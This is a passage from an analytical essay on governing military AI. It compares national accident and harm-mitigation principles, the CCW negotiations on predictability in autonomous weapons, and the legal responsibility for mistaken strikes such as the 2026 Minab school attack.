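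Japan's text is more specific. The defence minister announced the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025) on 6 June 2025 (*Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025). The guideline covers equipment only up to the end of development, and it defines AI as machine-learning software, so it would probably not cover a modern version of Patriot's hand-written criteria for recognising missiles.

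The Japanese ministry first sorts projects by risk. A system is low-risk if its AI output does not affect any destructive function of the larger system it belongs to. The office running a low-risk project assesses it itself. All other systems undergo a legal and policy review before the project starts, and the ministry cancels those that fail. Those that pass count as high-risk and undergo technical reviews before the project starts and again before design approval, testing and operational use.

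Japan's technical reviews treat safety as preventing malfunction, separate from "reliability and validity". Reviewers ask five questions about reliability, on matters such as test metrics, realistic data and security, but only one about safety, which is whether the design includes a mechanism "to reduce the risk of AI system malfunction or serious failure/accident". The legal review covers the protection of civilians, and officials there check that the concept includes precautions to minimise damage to them.

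The Japan Times identified two weaknesses in the arrangement. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about data they consider intellectual property. The reviewers do include legal experts, and the ministry seeks outside technical opinions "as necessary".

The table compares the provisions in each text that deal most directly with accidents. Some governments mention other harms elsewhere in the same text.

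| Text | Heading for accidents | Words used | Harms named there | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | Risk assessment and mitigation | Risk | None | Risk assessment during development and deployment |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | Governable | Unintended consequences, unintended behaviour | None | Detection, disengagement, deactivation |
| Singapore, 2021 | Spread over all four principles | Errors, emergent behaviour, failure | Nearby personnel and assets, probably its own | Testing, defined uses, protection against attack |
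| NATO, 2021 | Governability | Unintended consequences, unintended behaviour | None | Human-machine interaction, detection, disengagement |
| Britain, 2022 and 2024 | Bias and harm mitigation; human-centricity | Unexpected or unintended harms | Civilians, own personnel, targets | Impact assessment, risk rating, monitoring, halting |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Preamble and measure J | Accidents, failures, unintended consequences | None; civilians appear in measure B | Detection, disengagement, other safeguards |
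| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Reliability and trustworthiness | Malfunctions, unintended consequences | None | Safeguards, including against bias |
| India, 2024 (official announcement) | Safety and security; reliability and robustness | Mission failures, unintended consequences | None | Evaluation criteria, guidelines for developers |
| Japan, 2025 | Ensuring safety | Malfunction, serious failure, accident | None; civilians appear in the legal review | Safety mechanism, reviews at four stages |

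Most of the provisions that list the fewest harms mention switching the system off. The British principles mention the widest range of people but do not mention switching the system off. No text in the table mentions escalation in its accident provision, since the Pentagon dropped it from the American draft.

### Whether a separate principle makes a difference

The main argument for a separate principle is that a system can meet its specification and still hurt people. Suppose an army uses face recognition at a checkpoint and accepts false alarms for up to 1 per cent of travellers. The program wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the majority and 5 per cent of a minority who make up a tenth of travellers. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.95 per cent, so it meets the specification. But members of the minority are ten times as likely to be wrongly stopped at gunpoint, and they account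 for just over half of all false alarms.

This is a bad specification, and the army should have set a limit for each group, but it could only do so for groups that someone had thought of. The British instruction to list everyone affected makes it more likely that someone will think of them, because the list comes before the team decides what to measure.

Testers count errors in situations that they or their colleagues chose, whereas a record of people hurt also includes causes that nobody thought to test. The inquiry into the Tornado shot down in 2003, for example, pointed to training and missing communications equipment, which no trial of Patriot's software alone would have revealed. Gowri likewise recommends repeated assessment after deployment to catch anomalies that developers missed.

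But such records have serious gaps. In case C, where an officer orders a strike on a warehouse that a program has labelled a command post, the army may never learn what the building contained. Suppose investigators reach 30 out of 300 strike sites and find no wrongly attacked building. By the 3/n formula for trials with no observed errors, this rules out only error rates above about 10 per cent, and only if the sites they reached are typical. Sites in territory the army has captured may not be typical. JSP 936 requires staff to monitor a system's performance, but Part 1 does not require anyone to count the people it has hurt, so Britain has the principle but does not guarantee the evidence that would make it most useful.

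Sceptics also argue, with good reason, that the same measures recur under every heading. An army that wants fewer accidents has to define a system's use, test the system, monitor it in service and be ready to stop it, whatever the principle is called. The Japanese ministry suggests the same software library for detecting changes in data under both operators' understanding and reliability, and a library for detecting outliers under safety. Britain puts the rule limiting a system's time and area of operation under reliability, the hazard analysis under requirements and the halting rule under risk management. The ministry warns staff against treating the principles in isolation.

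Liivoja finds that Singapore treats the risk of errors as part of reliability, while the other texts treat it separately. The contrast is clearest for Britain and less clear for the REAIM Blueprint, since Liivoja cites the same paragraph of the Blueprint under both harm mitigation and reliability. Singapore's engineers would probably run much the same tests as Britain's, which supports sceptics of the separation.

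Liivoja also warns against writing the principles into a future legal instrument merely as a list of "-ilities", and wants drafters to spell out what each one means. For example, the Indian announcement gives only five labels, so an officer could not tell from it whether the attack on the bus in case B was a failure of robustness or of safety, or who had to deal with it.

Another objection is that it is odd for an armed force to promise to reduce harm when causing harm is part of its job. The UK answers by separating harmful effects from "the intended military effects of certain capabilities". This distinction works when a drone hits the wrong vehicle, but it helps less when the law itself is in dispute. If officers disagree about whether ten expected civilian deaths would be excessive, they will also disagree about whether the principle covers those deaths as a harm.

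Harm mitigation still adds to the law. Liivoja points out that humanitarian law does not generally require armed forces to minimise harm. The nearest equivalent is the duty to take all feasible precautions, in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. Harm mitigation also applies outside attacks and protects a force's own soldiers. No rule of humanitarian law protects troops from friendly fire, so an army that did nothing about software that kept shooting down its own aircraft might not violate that law, but it would breach the British principle.

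A separate principle probably changes little in the laboratory. Its value lies in deciding who has to look for problems and what counts as a reason to stop. Under the British halting rule in JSP 936, severe harm is reason enough, even without proof that the system malfunctioned. This advantage comes from the rule, so a government that adopted the words "harm mitigation" without such a rule would gain very little.

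### Cases B, C and D

Case B, in which a drone tested in the desert attacks a bus in a snow-covered town, fits the British wording well, because the duty to mitigate harm applies again when a system is redeployed. Moving the drone should trigger a new risk assessment, and the assessors would have to list the town's residents, whom the desert assessment might have left out. JSP 936 also requires staff to monitor whether the surroundings still match the approved conditions, and developers to demonstrate that the system behaves safely outside them. These two duties concern reliability more than harm, and they are more likely to save the passengers, since a commander in a fast advance may not wait for a new assessment. Japan's guideline would help less, because its reviews end before operational use, after which the units manage the risk.

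The harm approach is most useful in case C. The program only gives advice, so governability offers little, and the program's overall accuracy may satisfy any reasonable test. Britain's ministry recognises that biased output can cause harm even when a person makes the decision. It says that a relevant expert should further check AI output that supports important or risky decisions, and that developers should identify alternative sources of information. An analyst with a recent photograph of lorries unloading food at the warehouse might have prevented the strike. Neither step is mandatory, however, and staff in a hurried headquarters would be likely to skip both.

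In Japan, the program's classification would depend on what officials counted as "the system." If it includes the aircraft that carries out the strike, the program affects a destructive function and needs a full review. If it includes only the headquarters computer, the program is low-risk and the project office can assess it alone, even though the program's error led to the strike.

Case D, the lawful strike on an ammunition depot, shows the difference between the two British principles, because harm mitigation has nothing to correct in that case. But suppose a staff without AI finds ten such targets a month, and each strike kills two civilians on average. With AI, the staff finds 30 targets and chooses its weapons better, so each strike kills one civilian on average. The strikes are all lawful and less deadly than before, but civilian deaths rise from 20 to 30 a month.

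A reliability test would count this as an improvement. Only human-centricity, which covers intended and foreseen effects, gives officials a reason to consider the total harm. Officials might answer that the additional strikes will end the war sooner and save more lives than they take. That could be true, but Part 1 of JSP 936 contains no method for weighing lives saved against lives lost, and the people making the judgment would be relying on their own forecast of the war.

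## Predictability and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The commander in case D could weigh two civilian deaths against an ammunition depot because they knew which building the bomb would hit and when. The user of an autonomous weapon may know much less. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of its targets, so its user may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The members of the CCW, the 1980 convention that restricts particular conventional weapons, have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about whether autonomous weapons need new rules. Much of that argument concerns predictability, which is how well users can foresee what a system will do and what effects it will have in the circumstances of use.

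As with reliability, IHL has no separate rule requiring predictability, but several of its rules depend on it. For example, commanders cannot compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage unless they have some basis for predicting that harm. A delegation from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security made this argument to the CCW's expert group on 2 September 2026, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2026).

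No weapon is perfectly predictable. Artillery shells scatter, but gunners know roughly how widely and can keep their fire away from a village. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Wind can move a bullet, but the shooter has chosen whom to aim at, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon is also uncertain whom it will attack.

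### How predictability differs from reliability

Reliability is a probability that testers estimate from many uses, while predictability depends on whether the people responsible can foresee what will happen in a particular use. A good anti-vehicle mine is reliable because it explodes almost every time a heavy vehicle drives over it, but the soldier who buries it cannot foresee whether that vehicle will be a tank or a school bus. A rocket that fails to explode one time in ten is unreliable, but an army that knows the failure rate can plan for it by firing more rockets and sending engineers to clear the duds.

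Two weapons can have the same error rate but differ in predictability. Suppose drone X attacks the wrong object in one engagement out of 100, at random. Drone Y attacks the wrong object every time on one day in 100, because of some unidentified mixture of light and weather, and makes no mistakes on other days. Both have an average error rate of 1 per cent. An army that uses drone X for 100 engagements a day should expect about one wrong attack daily and will hardly ever see more than five. If it uses drone Y instead, it will see 100 wrong attacks on about one day in 100 and none on the rest.

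A commander can use drone X's failure rate to estimate civilian harm, and may decide that the risk is acceptable in a desert but not near a town. For drone Y, an estimate of one mistaken attack a day would be incorrect every day. But if engineers discovered the cause, the army could keep drone Y on the ground in the weather that causes its mistakes, and it would then make fewer mistakes than drone X without any change to the machine. A government that set only a maximum failure rate would accept either drone and have no reason to look for the cause.

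### The ICRC's case and the American and Russian replies

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts all others. The ICRC starts from the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, which requires attackers to be able to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons. If nobody can do so for an autonomous weapon, its use is already unlawful. The ICRC wants states to state this explicitly for autonomous weapons and add specific limits, so that each army does not have to interpret the general rule itself.

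A weapon can also surprise its users even when its recognition software works perfectly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while soldiers are using it. A weapon launched with a description of the bus could strike it after the soldiers have left and it is again carrying only civilians. The ICRC therefore wants states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because these are much less likely to change status before the strike.

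The ICRC has a similar worry about autonomous weapons aimed at people. Soldiers may be wounded or surrender at any moment, after which attacking them is unlawful, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations.

Russia argues that existing law is enough. According to the United Nations transcript of a September 2026 meeting, its representative said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that Russia saw no convincing reason for extra preventive restrictions. The representative added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how its people control them.

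The United States also opposes a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes how American delegations rely on IHL and on the CCW's 2019 guiding principles, which they helped draft. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the delegations rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. An operator could arguably meet that standard with drone Y, since a person can act honestly and carefully while using a weapon whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

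The reply that existing law suffices has some merit. If using an unpredictable weapon is already unlawful, a new ban mostly repeats the law, and states have applied the general rules to new weapons before without a treaty for each one. But the general rule does not specify how much uncertainty is too much. Two armies could both accept it in good faith, and one might send a drone to search for targets over a whole province for ten hours while the other refused to.

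Some delegations also object that the proposed concepts do not appear in existing IHL. According to Varella, Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the new problem, not whether its wording is already in the law. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons will reduce harm is a reasonable argument against banning all of them, but a poor one against requiring predictability, because a government could support the claim only with evidence about what its weapons will do.

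### The 2019 principle and the text of December 2025

One of the eleven guiding principles that the CCW's members endorsed in 2019 covers accidents indirectly, by calling for risk assessments and mitigation measures throughout the design, development, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapon system. The states did not specify which risks to assess, how to measure them or what to do if they were too high. An army that assessed a drone's risks, recorded a 1 per cent error rate and then used the drone in battle would have followed the principle.

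Since then, many states have favoured a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In December 2024, 166 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution that mentioned this approach, according to Perrin's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (2025). The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, built the approach into a "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks from 2024 to 2026.

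The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records provisional consensus on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), with no part final until the whole text was. Its description of these weapons applies even if a person has set the target's parameters, but autonomous navigation alone is not enough. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, cites the American LUCAS drone, used against Iran in February 2026, as evidence that the issue is no longer theoretical. But RSIS describes a drone that navigates autonomously towards a target. If a person chose that target, the drone falls outside the group's description.

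Under the central provision on predictability, states may not use an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. This restricts the weapon's use but does not ban the weapon itself. Ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, had proposed a complete prohibition on systems "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability" (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2021).

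The narrower wording makes sense, because a weapon's effects may be foreseeable in one place and not in another. The drone in case B, which passed its trials in a desert, might be lawful there and unlawful in a snow-covered town. But the commander probably thinks the drone will behave in the town as it did in the desert. The rule clearly stops an army that knows it cannot foresee the effects, but it is less likely to stop one that wrongly believes it can. That army depends on the other measures in the text to discover its mistake.

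#### Limits on time, area and engagements

The states agreed provisionally that they "should" ensure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects of an autonomous weapon. Suggested measures include limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out on its own.

A simple calculation shows why limiting a weapon's area and hours of operation makes it more predictable. Suppose civilian lorries that match a drone's target description appear at random, on average one every ten hours in a district of 100 square kilometres, and that the drone notices every lorry in its area. The expected number of such lorries is then m = 0.001 × area × hours, with area in square kilometres, and the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

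| Area | Time | Expected civilian lookalikes | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 square kilometres | 30 minutes | 0.005 | 0.5 per cent |
| 100 square kilometres | 1 hour | 0.1 | 10 per cent |
| 400 square kilometres | 10 hours | 4 | 98 per cent |

The drone and its software are the same in every row. A commander can reasonably expect the drone to hit no civilian lorry on the shortest mission, but should expect it to hit at least one on the longest.

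The calculation fails if the lorries do not arrive at random. Villagers fleeing an advance might leave in a column of 40 vehicles on a road that had been empty all day. A cap on engagements protects them better than the other limits because a drone that may attack only once can destroy only one lorry, even if the forecast is wrong.

An army could get around the cap by launching 50 such drones. The group listed the number of engagements as part of the "scale of the operation", which suggests a cap for the whole operation, but it set no figure for this or any other limit. Under the December text, states should also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

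#### Ending the mission, testing and training

The weapons should also be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a timer is enough. The clause is more specific than measure J of the Political Declaration. A timer suits a drone that has lost its radio link, and it limits how far ahead a commander has to foresee. But it doesn't prevent mistakes before it runs out, and a drone that blows itself up over a street may hurt people there.

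Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. Such changes make a weapon harder to predict because it no longer matches the one the army tested.

States should also make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects in different circumstances. They should do this by testing the weapon, including in "realistic simulations" of operational use, and by training commanders and operators. Realistic trials in varied weather offer the best chance of finding the condition that makes drone Y fail. The text sets no minimum amount of testing, and a two-week trial can easily miss a condition that arises on one day in 100.

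The December text uses the phrase "unintended engagements", which the Pentagon uses in its directive on autonomous weapons, but does not define it. Under the text, states should reduce the risk of such engagements by providing interfaces that people can understand, guidance consistent with IHL, and training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. All three measures address the people who use the weapon. They might well have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Better training would not have helped the operators of drone Y, since nobody could have told them about the fault. The text also has a clause on investigating incidents.

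### The four words added in 2026

The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" do not appear in the December text. The chair circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and made it part of a draft final report on 7 July, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the August opening session. Paragraph 39(c) of that draft covered all four qualities. The ICRC's working paper summarises one of the draft's requirements as ensuring that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets are "adequately predictable and reliable".

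Paragraph 39(c) went further than the ban on unforeseeable effects, which had become paragraph 32, because it also covered how the weapon itself worked. For example, a navy could make the effects of a poorly understood torpedo fairly predictable by releasing it only in an empty stretch of sea, but that would not explain how the torpedo worked. The ICRC wanted both paragraphs, arguing that together they put the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

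In August the chair circulated further suggestions, which renumbered the clause 40(c) and dropped the word "adequately". When delegations debated it on 2 September, Ukraine, Peru, Mexico, Spain and Panama all favoured keeping it, according to the UN's transcript. Mexico thought the terms would help secure human control and accountability. Ukraine's representative regarded predictability and reliability as common sense, since anyone responsible for using such a weapon, at any level of command, would want them. That view deserves some weight because Ukraine depends heavily on drones in its own war.

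Australia could accept the clause but wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore and Japan agreed and supported a French proposal. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard the clause set. Without a qualifier, a strict reader could conclude that no weapon meets the standard, since even a rifle sometimes jams.

The word "adequately" is useful only if readers know what the weapon has to be adequate for. Australia's answer was that people must understand the weapon well enough to exercise judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within IHL. On that test, drone X might be adequate over open sea but not near a town. Drone Y would be hard to justify anywhere civilians might be, at least until engineers found the cause of its errors.

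Britain wanted the qualifier "sufficiently". Its representative also said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely. Britain took traceability to mean being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, and considered this so close to explainability that the text could refer to explainability alone.

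An army can make an attack traceable even if nobody can explain why a neural network scored an image as it did. It can record which version of the software ran, which image the sensor took and what score the network gave it. An investigator would want these records whether or not anyone could explain the score.

Utrecht University's delegation agreed that the labels' meaning was uncertain. It proposed spreading their substance through the text instead of collecting them in one clause, and argued that much of that substance was already there.

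| Term | Ordinary technical meaning | Where the delegation found the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Users can foresee behaviour and effects | The ban on unforeseeable effects, paragraph 32 |
| Reliability | The system performs its function at a known, high rate | Paragraphs on stable performance, testing and biased data |
| Explainability | People can understand why the system gave an output | Requirements that people understand expected use, effects and limitations |
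| Traceability | People can reconstruct how the output came about | Barely covered; the delegation proposed a sentence on keeping operational logs |

The proposal would have kept the substance of 40(c) if the group could not agree on the provision itself. Its weakness is that paragraph 32 covers only effects. An army could satisfy it by keeping a poorly understood weapon in a small, empty area, and would not have to learn how the weapon works before using it somewhere busier.

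### What the last day removed

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed clause, again numbered 39 because he had deleted an earlier paragraph. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the terms as agreed language under IHL, and he added wording to clarify what the terms meant in this context. The deleted paragraph would have told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The chair thought it might return in later negotiations.

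Most of the governments that spoke that morning said they could accept the new draft or broadly supported it. South Korea, Canada and France were ready to accept it unchanged. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further. Russia welcomed progress but said several points needed more work.

The United States was satisfied with the overall approach, but its representative said that the text should state existing legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not one. The demand was reasonable, but the group could have met it by placing predictability among the recommended measures, as the chair's draft seems to have done.

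The next day, opposition from the United States and Russia raised doubts about whether there would be an agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). In the afternoon the chair stopped the official clock and moved the negotiations to a private meeting. The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The official date is 4 September, although the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

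The adopted report contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch, which has followed the talks for years. It lists other losses too:

- references to the design and development of weapons;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
- the wider standard of international law, which the report narrows to IHL.

The chair described the report slightly differently when he presented it to the convention's members later in September. According to him, human judgement and control must ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, a phrase that could include some human rights law.

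Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* gives more detail from a *Washington Post* article of 26 September. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The *Post* relied on three people familiar with the private talks and on documents it had seen. Neither government responded to its questions.

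Austria complained at the September meeting about late changes by "a few delegations", without naming them. The evidence as a whole is good evidence that the United States and Russia insisted on the cuts, but it does not rule out quiet support from others, since the chair had said that several delegations disliked the terms.

The chair told the convention's members that the report still includes a description of autonomous weapons, prohibitions based on international humanitarian law, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

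The ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects probably stayed in the text as well. It had been paragraph 32 since July, and a few hours before the adoption Türkiye listed that paragraph among the firmest provisions remaining, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye said it would join the consensus only on the understanding that these provisions reflected existing obligations and created no new ones.

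If paragraph 32 did survive, an army still may not knowingly use a weapon whose effects it cannot foresee, but states lost a reason to examine beforehand how the weapon works. Under the July draft, a ministry buying drone Y would have had to ask whether its targeting functions were adequately predictable, and might have looked for the condition that made it fail. Under the adopted report, the ministry could point to a low average error rate, and a commander who did not know about the hidden condition would believe that the effects were foreseeable. Legal reviews, which check whether a weapon can be used lawfully, remained in the text on the last afternoon, so a careful reviewer could still ask whether the weapon is predictable, though the text no longer contains wording that would prompt the question.

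### The mandate to 2028

In November the convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit killing without human control or accountability. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states had called for negotiations by September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

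Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate". Over the next two years the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The conference's president expected the talks to clarify which weapons IHL already prohibits and which ones states could regulate. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

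The mandate allows states to propose the four terms again. Australia's version of the clause may have the best prospects, because it ties predictability to the judgement that commanders must already exercise under IHL. It would still need American and Russian consent. Governments that want a stricter rule could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

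## Legal responsibility and investigation after an accident

Lawyers must judge today's accidents under existing law, whatever the CCW's members agree by 2028. IHL has no special rule for accidents, and a government cannot escape responsibility simply by calling civilian deaths a mistake. The legal outcome depends mainly on whether the people who planned and approved the attack took the care the law requires.

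The most serious current case is the destruction of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign. Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. The report relies on unnamed officials involved in an investigation that the Pentagon has not published. Early accounts reported three missiles and up to about 175 deaths.

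The building once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that Iranians separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, adding a fence, public entrances and a painted sports field. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still classified it as a military target. The strike resembles case C, in which an officer orders an attack on a civilian warehouse that a program has labelled a command post, except that here the wrong label came from an old database.

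### What the law requires of someone using an imperfect system

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The use of the Minab building before 2013 was therefore irrelevant. If attackers doubt whether a school or other normally civilian object has a military use, they must presume that it does not. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains these rules, but according to Just Security the main ones are customary law, which binds the United States anyway.

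The treaty does not set a percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach. The tank-recognition software's alerts are mostly wrong in a district full of civilian vehicles and nearly always right on a road full of tanks. In the district, an officer who fired on an alert alone would be more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a tank, and could hardly claim to have distinguished between them. On the road, the same alert might be a reasonable basis for an attack. Whether the officer may rely on the software therefore depends on where it is used as well as how accurate it is.

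Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, has a weakness because the estimate of harm assumes the target was correctly identified. If planners really believed the Minab building was an unoccupied military facility, they could have expected almost no civilian deaths.

When doubt remains about a target, it is usually better to look again, as the third rule discusses, than to average the possible outcomes. Suppose planners are 98 per cent sure that a building is a barracks, and the alternative is a school with 120 children inside. If a strike would kill everyone in the building, the average is 2.4 child deaths, which might look acceptable, but the actual number would be either zero or 120. A staff that approved 100 such strikes should expect to hit two schools.

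The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security argues that using data that was years out of date is hard to reconcile with this standard, since the building did not move and unclassified satellite pictures showed what it had become. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* similarly argues that because journalists identified the school from open sources, military staff could presumably have done so too. On this view, the duty to verify covers every stage of targeting, including the one at which software classifies objects.

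AI makes it harder to judge what is "feasible" because it lets a staff prepare far more targets in the same time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare each target with recent pictures, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working an eight-hour day. That is a heavy load for one day, but over several weeks of planning a fairly small team could have checked most fixed targets in advance.

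The law allows commanders to take into account the military value of surprise, and the Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the duty to verify would mean very little if commanders could choose any schedule and then plead lack of time.

In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo explains that planners can select the datasets that targeting platforms use, and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo would treat planners' use of outdated data in such a system as a failure to take feasible precautions in its own right.

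Defenders also have a duty to protect their own civilians, and Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the possibility that Iran breached it by placing a school beside a likely target. Even if Iran did, the attacker's duties would remain.

### Honest and unreasonable mistakes

IHL allows for some mistakes by people acting on incomplete information. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) discusses the lawyer Marko Milanovic's distinction between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes of fact. Attackers who make an honest and reasonable mistake do not violate IHL, although no treaty states this expressly. If their mistake is honest but unreasonable, they violate it, because they must have neglected some feasible precaution.

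Milanovic's examples come from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. A pilot aimed at a railway bridge, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross it. An American crew bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because an outdated map led them to believe it was a Yugoslav supply directorate. Milanovic considers the embassy mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since there were many ways to avoid it. The Minab case looks much more like the embassy bombing than the attack on the bridge.

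American doctrine is similar. According to Just Security, a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the American rule, and a sincere but negligent one does not.

When someone makes a mistake by relying on a machine, whether the mistake was reasonable should depend on what they knew, or could have found out, about the machine's errors. An officer has some basis for trusting software that performed well in trials under similar conditions, but no basis for trusting it without any idea of how often it fails. Testing therefore has legal as well as technical value, because the results may later be evidence that an officer's trust was justified.

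Nasu (2025) distinguishes the use of targeting law in training and supervision during combat from its use by judges afterwards. A commander may sensibly tell staff to accept labels from a well-tested program unless they see a sign that a label is wrong. A judge would still have to ask whether there was such a sign at the time, and a playground in a satellite picture would be a fairly clear example.

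### Friendly fire and the duty to one's own soldiers

These rules would not have helped the airmen killed by Patriot batteries in 2003, because IHL mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer taking part in the fighting. The airmen's families have to rely on domestic law or human rights law.

The leading British case is *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013. Some of the claims arose after one British Challenger tank fired on another in Iraq in 2003 and killed two of its crew. These claimants alleged that the ministry had been negligent in not fitting equipment that would have helped crews identify friendly tanks, and in not training crews well enough to recognise vehicles. Other claims concerned soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Land Rovers, and some of these relied on the right to life in the European Convention on Human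 Rights.

The judges agreed unanimously that British soldiers keep their convention rights when they serve abroad. By four votes to three, they let the claims proceed towards trial, without deciding whether the ministry had broken the law. The majority thought courts should not second-guess high-level policy or decisions made under fire, but saw room for claims about decisions that fall between the two, such as earlier choices about equipment and training.

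If the British army issued a target-recognition program without testing it on friendly vehicles, and the program led one crew to fire on another, the decision to issue it would probably fall into that middle ground. The three dissenting judges worried about bringing military decisions into court, and their concern is reasonable, since officers who expect a lawsuit may delay useful equipment as well as dangerous equipment. American soldiers have no comparable route because the Feres doctrine, from a 1950 Supreme Court decision, generally bars them from suing their government for injuries connected with their service.

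### Individuals, commanders and states

One strike can raise several kinds of responsibility, and an honest mistake affects each of them differently.

| Kind of responsibility | What an accuser must prove | Whether an honest mistake can lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by an individual | A serious breach of IHL and a guilty state of mind | Only if the person was reckless, and some courts may require more |
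| Command responsibility | Crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Only if a subordinate committed a crime |
| Military discipline | Neglect of a known duty | Yes, if the person was careless |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces | Yes, if the mistake was unreasonable |

*The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) points out that not all violations are war crimes. The state of mind required for a war crime is disputed. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, as does the ICRC. A reckless attacker accepts that civilians may be hit without being certain that they will be. Ordinary negligence is not enough under either approach. Hathaway and Khan find significant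 support for punishing recklessness but concede that the case law is inconsistent.

When an officer relies on AI, the line between recklessness and negligence can depend on whether the officer knew how often the software was wrong. An officer who knows that most of a program's alerts are wrong and fires on one without checking has accepted the risk, while an officer who never saw the error rate is probably negligent at worst. Criminal law alone would therefore give staff a reason not to ask how well their software works, so an army has to tell them its error rate.

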